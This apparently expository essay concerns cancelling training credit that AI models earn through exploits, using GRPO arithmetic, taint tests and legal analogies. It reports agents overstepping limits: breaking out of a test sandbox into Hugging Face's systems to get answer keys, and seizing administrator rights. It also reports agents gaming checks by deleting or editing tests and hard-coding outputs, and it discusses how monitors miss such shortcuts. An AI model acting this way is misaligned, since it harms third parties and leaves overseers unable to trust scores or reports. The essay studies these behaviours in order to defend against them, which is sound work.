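# Excluding gains won through exploits from the credit assigned in AI training

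## How training rewards a successful exploit

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An attempt can score well because the model did the work, or because it tampered with a test or copied a leaked answer, and an ordinary training algorithm reinforces both kinds of behavior. To exclude the gains from exploits, developers have to decide which scores are affected and how much of the credit to cancel. They may also have to deal with later models that have already learned from those scores. Courts face a loosely similar problem when they confiscate the profits of a wrong and try to leave lawful earnings alone.

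An incident in July 2026 brought the problem to wide attention. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps) must attack a flawed program and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof of success. Agents running mainly on an internal research model left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face was a little more cautious in its own timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to the benchmark's challenges and solutions.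 Hugging Face interpreted the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks.

The attack did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct flag by another illegitimate route. They kept going because some of them had read the benchmark's public documentation and expected the grader to check how they had found the flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, therefore concluded that the attack was mainly a search for information about the scorer and only secondarily a theft of answer keys. But OpenAI's in-house grader checked only the flag itself, so a flag obtained by cheating earned the same mark as one obtained by the assigned attack.

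An evaluation measures a model without changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the break-in itself reinforced nothing. But OpenAI's investigators then reviewed earlier training runs, where scores do change the model, and found similar conduct. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent reached the hidden library through a flaw in the task's setup and copied it into its submission. It received positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent was told to give a post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It took administrator rights over its environment, changed the time there, and also received positive reward.

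OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating became more frequent over the training runs, and the company thinks this may have contributed to what its agents did in July. The increase alone doesn't show that training reinforced the cheating, since a more capable model may find more loopholes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects studies that disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero is more certain about reinforcement. He calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat, and the arithmetic of a training update supports this.

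### Proxy reward and true reward

The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a task, including every output, action and observation. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses, for instance 1 if a program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails them. The *true reward* is the score the designers would give if they could check what they care about. Usually they can't, at least not for millions of attempts, so they train on a proxy. In Rogero's examples, user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation and unit tests are a proxy for working code.

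An *exploit*, or reward hack, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward in a way the designers forbid or did not intend. (In computer security the word also means an attack on a software flaw. The tasks in ExploitGym are exploits in that sense, so an agent that carries out the assigned attack has not hacked its reward.) In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems, with a reward of 3.0 points for passing the unit tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The tests ran through a function that the model's own code could redefine. A submission that bypasses the tests this way gets the same 3.0 points as a correct program, though its true reward is zero. The model learned to do this during training, without any prompt or prior fine-tuning that encouraged it.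 Real tasks are often less clear-cut, and OpenAI concedes that developers sometimes want a model to find a hidden shortcut.

There are good reasons to grade only a model's final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model whose first version, R1-Zero, earned reward for correct final answers and for following a required format, with no constraint on its reasoning. The developers chose not to have a second neural network judge the answers because they had found that policies learn to hack such judges during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the judges takes a lot of computation. A fixed rule that compares final answers is harder to hack, but it gives a correct answer the same score whether the model solved the problem or got the answer through an exploit.

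### One group of eight attempts

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm now in wide use for tasks that a program can grade. The policy attempts the same task several times, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and the grader scores each attempt. GRPO then turns each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

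$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over that one group. Training makes every token (roughly, every word fragment) that the policy wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage sets how strongly. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift away from a reference model, but neither of those terms depends on how the policy reached its answer.

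Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a programming task. Two solve it honestly, three pass the tests through an exploit, and three fail honestly. The grader records five passes and three failures. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(5 × 3)/8, about 0.484. A pass therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, and a failure gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484.

| Attempts | Number | Proxy reward | True reward | Advantage |
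|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Exploit that passes | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.77 |
| Honest failure | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |

The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for the method in general. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +0.72 and −1.21. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives +0.375 and −0.625. Under all these conventions, the exploits have exactly the same advantage as the honest passes.

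Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an identity that makes the effect on the policy easier to read. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction of parameter change that would make the passing attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the failing ones. In the group of eight, three of the five passing attempts are exploits, so they supply three-fifths of $\bar{s}_+$. Written out, the update pushes toward the exploits with a weight of 0.29 and toward the honest passes with a weight of 0.19, and it pushes away from the honest failures with a weight of 0.48. Some of those failures may have been one line short of a real solution. The exploits also raise the group's mean and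 alter its standard deviation, which changes the advantage of every honest attempt beside them, so any remedy that alters the exploits' rewards will shift the other five numbers as well.

The same formula favours exploits even more on tasks that the policy cannot solve. If all eight attempts fail honestly, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which Bay and Yearick call silent. If one of the eight instead passes by an exploit, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38. The exploit is then the only success the algorithm can reinforce, and its weight in the policy update is 0.33, more than the combined weight of the three exploits in the mixed group.

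Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44 percent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, when the group size is eight. That figure includes groups in which every attempt succeeds, so it overstates how often an exploit could be the only success in its group. On an impossible task, every honest attempt fails, and such tasks turn up in training by accident. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it had no way to open. The company says the scale of its runs makes it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Similarly, the July evaluation involved 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board where they coordinated.

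A group's rewards also provide no training signal when every attempt passes. Once a policy uses an exploit on all eight attempts, the grader reports a perfect score, all eight advantages are zero, and the rewards from that task no longer push the policy toward the exploit or away from it.

### Three routes to credit

Reward in reinforcement learning is the most direct way for an exploit to earn credit, but developers also train models on comparisons between answers and on text that earlier models wrote. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, went through all three kinds of training, so it illustrates the routes by which an exploit could earn credit, whether or not its data contained exploits at each stage.

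In the group of eight, the exploit is reinforced through a reward in reinforcement learning. The grader assigns a reward based on the outcome, and the algorithm computes an advantage and updates the policy within the same training step. A developer who wants to intervene has to do so between the grading and the update, or else deal with a policy that has already changed.

Training can reward an exploit when the exploit produces the answer that a judge prefers. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, developers collect pairs of answers and record which one a person or another model prefers. They commonly use the pairs to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts the preference as a score, and use that score as the proxy reward. DeepSeek-AI gathered 66,000 pairs for helpfulness, had an earlier model judge each pair four times, averaged the results, and kept only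 pairs with a clear difference. The helpfulness assessment covered only the final summary, not the reasoning behind it, so an answer obtained through an exploit could win a comparison if its summary was good. The reward model may then learn to favour whatever made that answer look good, and reward that feature on unrelated requests. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

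In *rejection sampling*, a model produces many candidate answers, a filter keeps the best, and the developer fine-tunes a model to reproduce them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the resulting DeepSeek-R1 dataset had about 800,000 samples, including material unrelated to reasoning. A filter that keeps whatever passes the tests would keep five of the eight attempts in the worked example, three of them exploits. Fine-tuning then makes each of the five more likely. This method uses no group mean or negative advantage. A developer can also reuse the saved text to train other models.

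The last two routes can connect to the first. Rogero describes a case that OpenAI reported in April 2026, in which several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. The policy learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those outputs, which led the new models to mention them too. The credit passed from a flawed score into a policy, then into a dataset and on into further models. Mentioning goblins is not a serious breach of the rules, but credit from a stolen answer could spread the same way.

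### What the law can lend

Legal systems have several distinct responses to wrongful gain, and they differ in what they measure and whom they serve.

*Tracing* means identifying what wrongly taken property has been turned into. If a thief buys a car with stolen money, tracing links the money to the car, and the money's owner may then be able to claim the car.

*Disgorgement* is a court order to give up the profit made from a wrong. The court bases the amount on the wrongdoer's gain, which may be larger or smaller than the victim's loss.

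In *forfeiture*, the state takes property that came from an offence or was used in one. A smuggler can lose the boat as well as the proceeds.

A *penalty* is a sum imposed to punish or deter. It can exceed the gain, leaving the wrongdoer worse off than if they had done nothing wrong.

Each of these legal measures has a rough counterpart in training. Following an answer obtained through an exploit into a dataset resembles tracing, and cancelling the reward that an exploit earned resembles disgorgement. Throwing out a whole trajectory, useful steps included, is closer to forfeiture. Scoring an exploit below an honest failure works like a penalty. These are analogies, not statements of law, and they concern what a developer should do with the score rather than who is liable for the conduct. Schneier raises the separate question of OpenAI's responsibility for an intrusion when he asks why the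 authorities were not charging it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on hacking.

The comparison may help because courts have long had to separate lawful from unlawful gain when the two are mixed. A dishonest trader may have put stolen money and honest earnings into one bank account, or made a profit partly by fraud and partly by ordinary work. Courts have rules for deciding which part to take, who has to prove what, and how far to follow the money through later transactions. Developers face similar decisions. In the group of eight, honest and dishonest passes contribute to a single update. Within one trajectory, a policy may write forty lines of sound code and then tamper with the test, and GRPO gives both the same advantage of +0.77.

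The main limit of the comparison with disgorgement is that the gain from training is not property that can be returned. Disgorged money goes from the defendant to a victim or the state, and the defendant's character need not change. A reward is only a number the algorithm uses to alter the policy. After the update, the gain is a changed disposition, spread across parameters that also hold what the policy learned honestly. A developer can prevent this change by cancelling the reward before the update, but cancelling it afterwards corrects only the record and leaves the policy as it was. A developer also can't deduct reward simply to settle past conduct, as a court does with a fine, because each deduction that enters an update is also training. A policy that loses reward whenever a monitor catches an exploit may learn to stop exploiting, or it may learn which exploits the monitor misses.

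## What makes a trajectory tainted

To exclude the gains from exploits, a developer first has to decide which trajectories contain them. An agent can try to cheat and fail, cheat when it didn't need to, or reach a correct answer by a method nobody wanted. Credit is *tainted* if an exploit contributed to it, and there are at least three ways to test for that.

The outcome test counts a trajectory as tainted if it earned the proxy reward but not the true reward, for instance by passing the visible tests and failing a hidden set. The conduct test counts it as tainted if the policy attempted a forbidden shortcut, even if the shortcut failed. The counterfactual test counts it as tainted if it would not have been rewarded with the loophole closed. A trajectory is tainted under all three if it produces a program that only prints the expected outputs of the visible tests, but their results differ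 in many less obvious cases.

The tests apply to single trajectories, but some formal definitions of reward hacking do not. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines it for a whole policy, by comparison with a *reference policy* that represents the behaviour the designers had in mind. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves two of eight tasks honestly, and the trained policy solves three honestly and exploits the grader on four more. The true reward has gone up, so this isn't reward hacking by this definition, even though four trajectories earned credit they shouldn't have. A developer can use the definition to judge a training run, but not to decide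 which of the eight rewards to cancel.

### Attempts and successful exploits

The outcome and conduct tests diverge widely in the data that Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, collected. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempt programming-contest problems over as many as three turns, with feedback from the visible tests after each turn. This produced 173,561 trajectories. In one version of the environment the agent could edit the test file as well as its own solution, and in the other the test file was read-only. Twelve hidden test cases per problem stood in for the true reward. Each trajectory has two labels:

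$$\text{ACT} = a, \qquad \text{OUTCOME} = a \times g$$

The value of $a$ is 1 if the final files contain at least one of four shortcuts: tampering with the tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, adding special branches for the visible inputs, or bypassing the evaluation, for example by exiting the program early. The value of $g$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Otherwise, each is 0. ACT is therefore a conduct test, and OUTCOME adds a conduct requirement to the outcome test.

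Without that added requirement, about a third of the trajectories caught in the read-only environment would be honest mistakes. A GPT-5.4 judge classified 8,354 programs there that passed the visible tests as honest but wrong, meaning they had bugs the visible tests happened to miss. The plain outcome test would group them with the 16,424 successful shortcuts. Honest mistakes don't deserve a reward either, but the remedy for them is a better set of tests.

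Across the whole dataset, 34,273 trajectories have the ACT label and 17,051 have the OUTCOME label. When the test file was read-only, 79 percent of the attempted shortcuts were also successful exploits, compared with fewer than 5 percent when it was editable. In about 4,100 of the editable cases, the agent emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution at all. Another 150 trajectories, all read-only, contained a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests. In nearly all of these, the agent added branches for the visible inputs to a routine that already solved the hidden cases.

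Jiang and colleagues had the judge examine 136,900 trajectories individually. They labeled the other 36,661 negative by rule, because these had failed the visible tests and had not changed the test file. A second model, Gemini-2.5-pro, agreed with the judge about shortcuts on 95.9 percent of 107,035 trajectories from earlier collections. A human annotator, with a language model's help in reading the code, agreed with the final labels on 97.0 percent of 305 trajectories. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for the second model and 0.94 for the human. The human sample was designed to cover each category, so its 3 percent disagreement rate isn't an error rate for the whole dataset.

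The annotator and the labels disagreed nine times. In two cases, the judge had flagged a program that always prints the same constant. This looks like hard-coding, but the constant was the right answer for every possible input. In five cases, the agent had edited the test file and the annotator didn't count the edit as a shortcut. The other two were borderline special-casing. So even the conduct test sometimes requires a judgement about what an edit was for.

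The choice of label also affects monitors trained on it. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a monitor gives a shortcut a higher suspicion score than an honest trajectory on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. In the editable environment, monitors trained on ACT labels scored between 0.962 and 0.998. Monitors trained on OUTCOME labels detected successful exploits fairly well, but scored between 0.133 and 0.650 on attempts in general. Most of them ranked attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work, because their training labels counted failed attempts as clean. The gap was much smaller with read-only tests, and for some monitors it almost vanished.

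### Closing the loophole

Hidden tests don't catch a correct answer that the model got by cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, studied policies that exploit a loophole while writing out reasoning that looks innocent, so they needed labels that didn't depend on the reasoning. They define a hacking sample as a response that can obtain the proxy reward only while the loophole exists. Some of the loopholes they planted were leaks in the prompt, such as the answer to a mathematics problem disguised as the problem's ID number. Others were flaws in the grader, such as a mathematics verifier that also accepted any negative number, or a code verifier that accepted any program containing the word "else".

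When the grader was flawed, Wang and colleagues checked the same response again with a repaired verifier. When the answer had leaked, they put a wrong answer in the prompt and checked whether the policy now failed. They note that this second test is stricter than deleting the hint. A policy that can solve the problem but copies anyway may well pass when the hint is missing and fail when it is wrong, so deleting the hint can miss that the policy relied on it.

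Regrading a response and rerunning a policy can also give different verdicts on the same trajectory. Some policies trained with the flawed mathematics verifier learned to leave their reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. If the reasoning gives 48 and the response is −48, a repaired verifier rejects it, but without the flaw the policy might have answered 48 and passed. Regrading is the better guide to training credit here because the update reinforces the response the policy gave. It also takes little compute. If the answer leaked, a rerun is needed, because a correct answer passes any verifier that checks only answers. A single rerun can succeed or fail by luck, though, because the policy samples its outputs at random.

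Both procedures require someone to know the loophole already. Wang and colleagues knew it because they had planted it, but in an ordinary training run a developer can't close a loophole that no one has found. The conduct test has a different weakness because it requires the shortcut to leave a trace. In the coding experiments with leaked solutions, the policy wrote plausible derivations after the fact. A monitor that read them scored below 0.1 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

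### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six cases, using the plain outcome test without the conduct requirement.

| Case | Outcome test | Conduct test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed shortcut: the agent hard-codes the visible outputs, gets one wrong and fails | Clean | Tainted | Clean, as there is no reward to lose |
| Edited tests with a correct solution: the agent weakens a test that its program would have passed | Clean | Tainted | Clean |
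| Correct answer copied from a stolen key | Clean if the true reward covers only the answer; tainted if it also covers the method | Tainted | Tainted if the agent fails when the key is wrong |
| Unforeseen but permitted solution: the agent finds a formula that replaces a long calculation | Clean | Clean | Clean, unless someone mistakes the formula for a loophole |
| Impossible task: a visible test expects a wrong value, and the agent hard-codes it | Tainted | Tainted | Tainted |
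| Shortcut that the prompt allowed: the agent prints the visible outputs after reading that this counts as success | Tainted | Clean by the prompt; tainted by the designers' aim | Tainted |

The counterfactual test seems closest to the idea of a wrongful gain, since it picks out reward that the agent would not otherwise have had. An agent that weakened a test but also wrote a correct program has no such gain, because the program would have passed anyway. Leaving its reward intact is reasonable as accounting, but it is risky in training because GRPO reinforces the whole trajectory. The reward for the correct program also makes the edit to the test more likely, and the policy may then make the same edit when its program is wrong. A developer therefore has good reason to apply the conduct test even where the exploit gained nothing.

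A failed shortcut is less urgent to address. Under pass-or-fail grading it earns no credit to cancel, and if other attempts in the group pass, it gets the same negative advantage as an honest failure. It can still matter when the grader gives partial credit, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, where a failed shortcut could keep the half point for compiling. The results with ACT labels suggest that failed attempts are also useful examples for a monitor.

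By all three tests, the exploit on the impossible task is tainted, even though the policy had no honest way to earn reward. This result concerns credit, not blame, and a developer who cancels the reward still has to repair the task. Beren, an AI blogger who wrote about the July 2026 incident, proposes a right of appeal, under which the agent could stop and report that a task is impossible, with evidence that a separate verifier can check, such as a missing file. To discourage frivolous appeals, the agent would also state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and training would reward it for an accurate estimate. Beren calls the proposal speculative, but it would give the agent an alternative to cheating or failing.

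### Attempts and unidentified wrongs in law

English criminal law uses a conduct test for attempts. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit an offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. They can be guilty even if the facts made the offence impossible, as when a thief reaches into an empty pocket, and the maximum penalty is generally the same as for the completed offence. Disgorgement depends on profit, so a thief who got nothing has nothing to surrender. In much the same way, the ACT label covers failed exploits and the OUTCOME label does not.

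The Act's distinction between preparation and attempt is also useful for agents. An agent that notes in its reasoning that it could edit the test file, and then writes an honest solution, has at most prepared to cheat. Jiang and colleagues draw the line differently, labeling the final files rather than the full history of actions. A shortcut that the agent writes and later removes leaves nothing in those files. Neither does trying to replace a read-only test file, since the environment ignores the replacement. Under the Act, either could count as an attempt. The Act's line seems better for training, because the tokens in which the agent tried to cheat are still in the trajectory and get credit for any reward it earns.

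The comparison is weaker on intent, because the statute requires an intention to commit the offence, while the dataset's labels are based on what the code does. Intent would have distinguished the two constant-printing programs from hard-coding, but a developer has no reliable way to establish it.

A developer may also be sure that something was wrong without knowing what. British courts face this problem in civil recovery, a procedure for taking the proceeds of crime without first convicting anyone. Part of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, *Civil recovery of the proceeds etc. of unlawful conduct*, covers property obtained "by or in return for" unlawful conduct. The claimant doesn't have to prove which kind of conduct produced the property if it must have been one of several kinds, all unlawful. The court in *The Serious Organised Crime Agency v Robb* confirmed that the claimant doesn't have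 to prove a specific offence either.

But the claimant does have to say what kind of conduct is in question. In *Director of Assets Recovery Agency v Green* (2005), the court held that a lifestyle with no identifiable lawful income was not enough by itself. In a 2006 High Court judgment published by the National Archives, naming mortgage fraud was enough. In *Fletcher v Leicestershire Constabulary*, the Crown Court couldn't identify the type of crime behind some hidden cash, so it considered that ground for forfeiture unavailable and instead ordered forfeiture because of what someone intended to use the money for. In criminal cases, prosecutors can also rely on circumstances that create an "irresistible inference" that property came from crime, according to an earlier ruling quoted in *R. v Smith*.

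Much of this carries over to training. The human annotator in the HackTrace audit agreed with the judge on the exact category only 78.5 percent of the time, mostly because hard-coding and special-casing are hard to tell apart. Since the designers forbid both, a developer doesn't need to know which one occurred. A sudden rise in a policy's score resembles the unexplained wealth in *Green*. It justifies a closer look, but the policy may simply have learned something. The inference of an exploit can also be irresistible, as in the problems Jiang and colleagues included where one visible test asserts a deliberately wrong value. An honest solution can't pass that test, so a pass proves an exploit even if no one can find it in the code.

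A developer doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof, because leaving a suspicious trajectory out of training loses some data but deprives no one of property. However, it risks discarding the most original honest solutions, which may also look the most suspicious.

### Whose rules count

The conduct test depends on someone having forbidden the shortcut, but the prompt, the grader and the designers' intentions may conflict. The prompts behind the HackTrace dataset deliberately permitted shortcuts. The prompt for the editable environment told the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and the one for the read-only environment stated that a program could recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. Jiang and colleagues still count such programs as shortcuts because they judge them against the designers' objective, a general solution that passes the hidden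 tests.

They used the permissive wording because a neutral prompt with read-only tests produced shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of 4,000 trajectories. But when they removed the phrase "by any means necessary" from the version with editable tests, 19.5 percent of trajectories still contained a shortcut, compared with 16.3 percent in the test set collected with the phrase. The agents evidently edited the tests because they could, and the encouragement made little difference.

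Judging a trajectory by the designers' objective makes sense for building a monitor but is harder to defend as a rule for assigning credit. If the prompt defines success as printing the expected outputs, a policy that prints them has followed its instructions, and cancelling its reward could teach it to second-guess instructions. A developer who wants a general solution would do better to ask for one in the prompt.

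Courts have argued about the same gap between the wording of a rule and its purpose. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court had to decide whether a murderer could inherit from his victim. Elmer Palmer, aged 16, poisoned his grandfather because he knew that his grandfather's will left him most of the estate and might be changed. The will was valid, and the majority admitted that the statutes, read literally, gave Palmer the property.

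Judge Earl, writing for the majority, refused to let Palmer have the inheritance. He argued that a case within the words of a statute falls outside it if the legislators couldn't have intended to include it. He also relied on a common-law maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong or gain property through a crime. To the objection that the ruling punished Palmer twice, he replied that it took no property from him and only stopped him from acquiring some. In training terms, this is a defense of zeroing against the charge that it is a penalty.

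Earl did not require proof that Palmer would otherwise have lost the inheritance. Palmer might have inherited eventually, or his grandfather might have outlived him or changed the will. The majority held that uncertainty against Palmer, who had created it. A developer could apply the same rule to an agent that copies a leaked answer to a problem it might have solved itself, and cancel the reward without working out whether it would have solved it.

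Judge Gray dissented. He thought the court was "bound by the rigid rules of law" on how a person can revoke a will, that the law had already punished Palmer, and that the majority was in effect writing a new will for a dead man. His concern about predictability also applies to training. If a developer decides after the fact what a task was for, the reward becomes noisier, and the policy may learn the reviewer's tastes instead of the task.

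Reading a rule by its purpose can also avoid penalizing legitimate behavior. Earl mentions a law in Bologna against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein there. Similarly, the programs that printed a correct constant match the description of hard-coding, but nothing is wrong with them.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies exploits of loopholes in the rules themselves. Its benchmark, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated rule systems, of which 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes and 40 contain invented loopholes. A model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and proposes a strategy. A second model simulates the result and scores it, and any strategy that exploits a loophole leads to a new rule against it. The prompts do not ask the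 model to look for loopholes.

After reinforcement learning, the model's strategies matched 61.25 percent of the historical amendments, and 90.85 percent of the strategies matched at least one amendment. Training accounts for only part of the 61.25 percent, because repeated sampling from the untrained model already matched 53.75 percent of the amendments. A language model did the matching, and its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

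In SocioHack, one strategy for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment. It included "hidden-city" ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. Whether such a strategy is tainted depends on the test. It is clean by the wording of the rules at the time, but tainted under the counterfactual test, because the later amendment would have removed its reward. The outcome test requires a view of what the regulation was for, and the amendments provide one here because they record what the rule-makers later objected to.

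Whether a trajectory is tainted therefore depends on the date of the rules used to judge it. In the drug-patent environment, the model found that manufacturers could delay a generic competitor through repeated 30-month stays, a practice Congress stopped in 2003. It then found strategies that bills still before Congress in 2026 would prohibit. Legal systems are generally reluctant to punish people for conduct that was lawful at the time, but a developer has less reason to hesitate, because relabelling an old trajectory under a new rule is a decision about what future models should learn. The newer rule is therefore usually the right one to apply.

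Developers probably can't rely on the policy to decide which trajectories are tainted. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. It did well on exploits that involved explicitly legal or ethical language but badly on those that rested on procedural ambiguity. Liu and colleagues caution that their simulator simplifies how institutions work. They also note that the historical amendments are an incomplete record, so a strategy that matches none of them could be a new loophole or a legitimate idea.

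### The misspecification objection

Some critics would reject the word "taint". Beren argues that reward hacking is better described as reward misspecification. The optimizer maximized the function that the developers wrote, and the developers dislike the result. Training gave the policy no sign of their dislike, because it reinforced each successful exploit. On this view, calling the credit tainted blames the policy for the developers' mistake, which they should fix by writing a better reward.

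The objection is right about responsibility, but developers still need to identify the affected trajectories, as Beren's own account of the July incident shows. A language model given OpenAI's published behaviour guidelines would have classified breaking into another company's systems as wrong if prompted, but neither the verifier nor the update used that judgement. Marking a trajectory as tainted applies the judgement to the reward, one case at a time, after the developers have seen what the policy did, and doesn't require anyone to hold the policy at fault.

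Writing a better reward in advance is also worth doing, but it has limits. In SocioHack, some strategies were reworked to fit the wording of each new rule while keeping the underlying exploit. Beren doubts that anyone could list every unwanted solution to a complex task beforehand. He adds that a verifier combined with a monitor is still a proxy, with errors that a policy can find. This is the more serious part of the objection, because it applies to even a good system of taint labels.

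For some trajectories, there may be no fact about what the designers wanted, because they never considered the case. Beren suggests marking these trajectories "unresolved", keeping them for later study, and often not updating on them.

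## How much of the reward to take away

An attempt can contain both an exploit and a good deal of honest work. Suppose an agent receives a broken program that fails all ten of its tests. The agent repairs the code until six tests pass, then deletes the other four. The grader runs the remaining tests, which all pass, and records a score of 1.0. When the developer restores the deleted tests and reruns the program, it scores 0.6.

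The *gross gain* of this trajectory is its whole reward, 1.0. The *net gain* is the part that the exploit added, 0.4. Cancelling the net gain leaves a reward of 0.6, while cancelling the gross gain is the same as zeroing the reward.

The effect of either choice on what the policy learns depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose three honest attempts at the same task score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The table uses Dr. GRPO's advantage, which is the reward minus the group mean.

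| Attempt | Nothing cancelled | Net gain cancelled | Gross gain cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six repairs, four deletions | +0.30 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Honest, 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Honest, 0.6 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Honest, 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

If the developer does nothing, training favours the attempt that deleted tests over every honest attempt, and discourages the honest attempt that repaired just as much code. Cancelling the net gain gives those two attempts the same reward. Cancelling the gross gain pushes the policy away from the deletion, but also away from the six sound repairs that share its advantage. A policy that is going to delete tests anyway then earns nothing for repairing code first.

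Cancelling only the net gain has the opposite weakness. On a harder task, where the three honest attempts score 0.2 each, a corrected reward of 0.6 is well above the group mean of 0.3. The trajectory then has an advantage of +0.3, the same as in the first group before any correction, and this reinforces the tokens that deleted the tests along with the rest. Over many updates this should roughly even out, because if six repairs earn 0.6 whether or not the agent deletes anything, attempts that leave the tests alone are reinforced equally. But this correction won't remove the habit from a policy that already has it, and if a monitor misses some of the deletions, deleting still raises the average reward.

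### Grading as if the tests had not changed

Restoring the tests and regrading is a simple case of a more general method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to compute a reward that ignores whatever an agent gained by influencing one part of its environment. They call this part the *delicate state*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. For a system that recommends articles, the user's preferences are delicate, since the system could earn a high reward by making the user more predictable.

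The delicate state can also be the reward function itself, as with test files. Penalizing an agent for changing it may then fail, because the changed function might no longer contain the penalty.

1. The designers divide the environment into the delicate state, $Z$, and everything else. Here $Z$ is the set of test files, and the program under repair belongs to the rest.
2. They choose a default action, $\bar{a}$, that they would trust. Here the default is to leave the tests alone.
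3. They work out the value the delicate state would have had under the default, written $Z_{\bar{a}}$. Here it is the ten original tests.
4. They compute the return from the agent's actual action, $a$, with the delicate state held at that value.

The resulting objective, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which action is best, is

$$\mathcal{U}^{\text{path}}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar{a}},\,a}$$

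where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward and $\pi$ is the policy that chooses the later actions. If the deletion was the last thing the agent did, the ordinary return is 1.0 and the path-specific return is 0.6, the same as after cancelling the net gain. In a causal diagram, the method removes the arrows that lead from the agent's action to the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this objective has no incentive to control the delicate state as a means to reward.

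Their toy example shows how this differs from a penalty. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the objective is calculated as if pushing left the person on the path, the short path is worth nothing and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. In the coding task, the equivalent is a maintainer removing four obsolete tests before the agent starts. The agent can then work with the remaining six without losing any reward.

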